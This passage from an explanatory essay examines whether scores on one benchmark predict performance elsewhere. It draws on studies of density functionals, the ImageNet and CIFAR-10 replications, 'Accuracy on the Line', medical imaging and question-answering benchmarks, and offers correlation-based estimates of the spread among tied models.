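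Aouina, Borlido and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Exchange-Correlation Functionals for Accurate Densities of Solids*, later compared energies and densities in the same materials. They tested 98 functionals on silicon, table salt and copper, for which nearly exact results had become available. On average, errors in the density and in the part of the energy that functionals approximate both shrank until about 2000 and then grew, so the newer functionals had not gained accuracy in energy at the expense of density in these solids. Many of the newer functionals had been fitted to molecules, and their success there may not have extended to solids. Aouina and colleagues also mention that developers had turned to other goals, such as predicting how well a material conducts electricity.

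Their results give a rough value for the correlation in the formula. Kendall's τ between the functionals' energy and density rankings was 0.48 for silicon, 0.58 for salt and 0.46 for copper. If the two quantities are jointly normal, these values correspond to correlations between about 0.66 and 0.79. The spread in density quality among functionals with equally good energies would then be 61 to 75 per cent of the spread among all functionals. The link is loose enough that M05, a heavily fitted functional, ranked 23rd for silicon's density and 95th for its energy.

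Functionals built to satisfy exact physical constraints tended to rank near the top for all three solids. This supports the view that known physics carries over better than a fit to examples, though three solids are a small sample.

### Old image tests and new photographs

The best-known case of a target that carried over is in image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade competing on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and had chosen their models' settings by looking at the test scores. Many people expected this tuning to account for part of the scores.

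Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested image classifiers on new test sets. They drew photographs from the same sources as the original images and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. On ImageNet, two of the best models scored 82.9 and 82.5 per cent on the old images, and both scored 72.2 per cent on the new ones.

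For CIFAR-10, the relation was close to

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

with both in per cent. A model that improved from 90 to 95 per cent on the old images would improve from about 79 to 88 on the new ones. If years of tuning had mainly fitted models to the old test images, later gains should have been worth less on new images, and they were worth more. Recht and colleagues point out that one kind of overfitting could still have escaped them. If tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the order and the slope would look just as they do.

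The researchers think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. They built one version of the ImageNet test from the photographs that human labellers had most often matched to the category, and models scored an average of 2 points higher on it than on the original. On another version, with photographs that labellers had chosen about as often as the original ones, the average was 12 points lower than on the original. All the labels were correct in both versions. The old scores therefore predicted the models' ranking well but their accuracy poorly, even on photographs from the same source.

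Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how this can happen. Each photograph has a difficulty *d*, and each classifier has a skill *s*. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − *d*), where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as skill exceeds difficulty (the cumulative normal distribution). If the difficulties follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

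Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers every score, but the order of the classifiers depends only on *s*. Applying the inverse of Φ puts the scores from any two such tests exactly on a straight line. The correlation ρ is then 1, and classifiers that tie on one test also tie on the other.

Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. In it, the link would weaken if the new test depended equally on *s* and on a second, unrelated skill that the old test does not measure. The correlation would drop to 0.71, and classifiers that tie on the old test would vary 71 per cent as much on the new one as all classifiers do.

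### Where the pattern holds and where it breaks

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in a wider set of over 3,000 trained models, from decades-old methods to modern neural networks. They measured how closely the points fit a straight line by R², the square of the correlation. The formula therefore gives the remaining spread among tied models as √(1 − R²), shown in the last column.

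| Original test and new test | Models | R² | Spread left among tied models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of it | 1,060 | 0.997 | 5 |
| ImageNet and Recht and colleagues' new images | 219 | 0.996 | 6 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 and the worst-scoring region in 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 | 13 |
| Wildlife photographs and new camera locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 | 34 |
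| Wildlife photographs and new camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 | 68 |

The link between models' scores on the original images and on new ones was very strong when the two sets were similar, and it held for satellite images from different years and regions. It was weaker for images from wildlife cameras, which differ in angle, lighting and background. For those images, the relationship between the two scores also differed between models pretrained on ImageNet and models trained from scratch, so two models with the same original score could perform differently at new locations because only one had been pretrained.

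The percentages depend on how mixed the group of models is, and this group was very mixed. The same two tests would show a lower correlation in a group of near-identical models, because those models would differ little in skill. This is why Miller and colleagues could find an almost perfectly linear relation, while D'Amour and colleagues found hardly any relation among copies of one model.

The pattern did not hold for medical images. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from a hospital not in the training data. Among models that scored 95 per cent on the original test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and scores on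 the original test did not indicate which models would remain accurate under a new procedure. Training on artificially altered images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

A higher score on one test can go with worse results on another. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can make the correlation between accuracy on the old and new tests negative. The formula uses ρ², so a correlation of −0.9 narrows the spread by 56 per cent, just as 0.9 does. Tuning such models to a high score would bring their results on the new test closer together but make those results worse on average.

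### Do gains on language benchmarks carry over?

Before chatbots, researchers tested language systems mostly by training them separately for each benchmark. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested 20 ways of building a question-answering system like this on 32 benchmarks. All 20 were published between 2016 and 2020 and had first done well on SQuAD, a popular benchmark, so their developers could easily have fitted them to its peculiarities.

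Improvements on SQuAD mostly carried over to other benchmarks. Across six benchmarks with questions written by people, Kendall's τ with the SQuAD ranking ranged from 0.69 to 0.94, even though some focused on arithmetic or combining several facts. The methods ranked differently on a few benchmarks. One method did badly on a set of news questions, perhaps because its text preparation suited SQuAD. Improvements also failed to carry over to bAbI, a set of short stories generated by a computer program.

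In that study, a method carried over, and it was trained afresh on every benchmark. A finished system is less adaptable, and one trained only on SQuAD does poorly on other benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's 2026 comparison of 61 language models is consistent with this, since benchmarks ranked the models much more consistently once every model had been trained for each test. A benchmark may therefore be a better guide to how good a model could become at a related task than to how good it is at release.

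The leading models' scores have held up well on fresh questions of the same kind, such as GSM1k. But benchmarks can rank models differently even when they seem to cover the same subject. Diddee and colleagues gathered questions on the same topic from different collections and compared how they ranked a group of mid-sized models. The models that did best on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could rank near the bottom when questions about the religion asked them to complete a passage. The top models on the multiple-choice test were not necessarily less knowledgeable than their scores suggested, because the format changed along with the questions, and practice with multiple choice alone can move a model's score by several points. But either ranking would be little help to a user who wants a model to write about Hinduism unless the user knows which format is closer to that work.

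Real work can differ even more from any benchmark, and success on one job may not extend to a similar one, as Yang and Wang found with annotation. A company could measure the link by testing a varied group of models on both the benchmark and a sample of its real tasks. It would need to include weak and old models, because the leaders' scores are too close together to reveal a correlation. Even then, the estimate would be rough. If 20 models showed a correlation of 0.9, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.76 to 0.96. Among models that tied on the benchmark, the spread in performance on the company's tasks could be anywhere from 28 to 65 per cent of the spread across the full group. The real uncertainty would be greater, since several of the 20 would probably come from the same developer.
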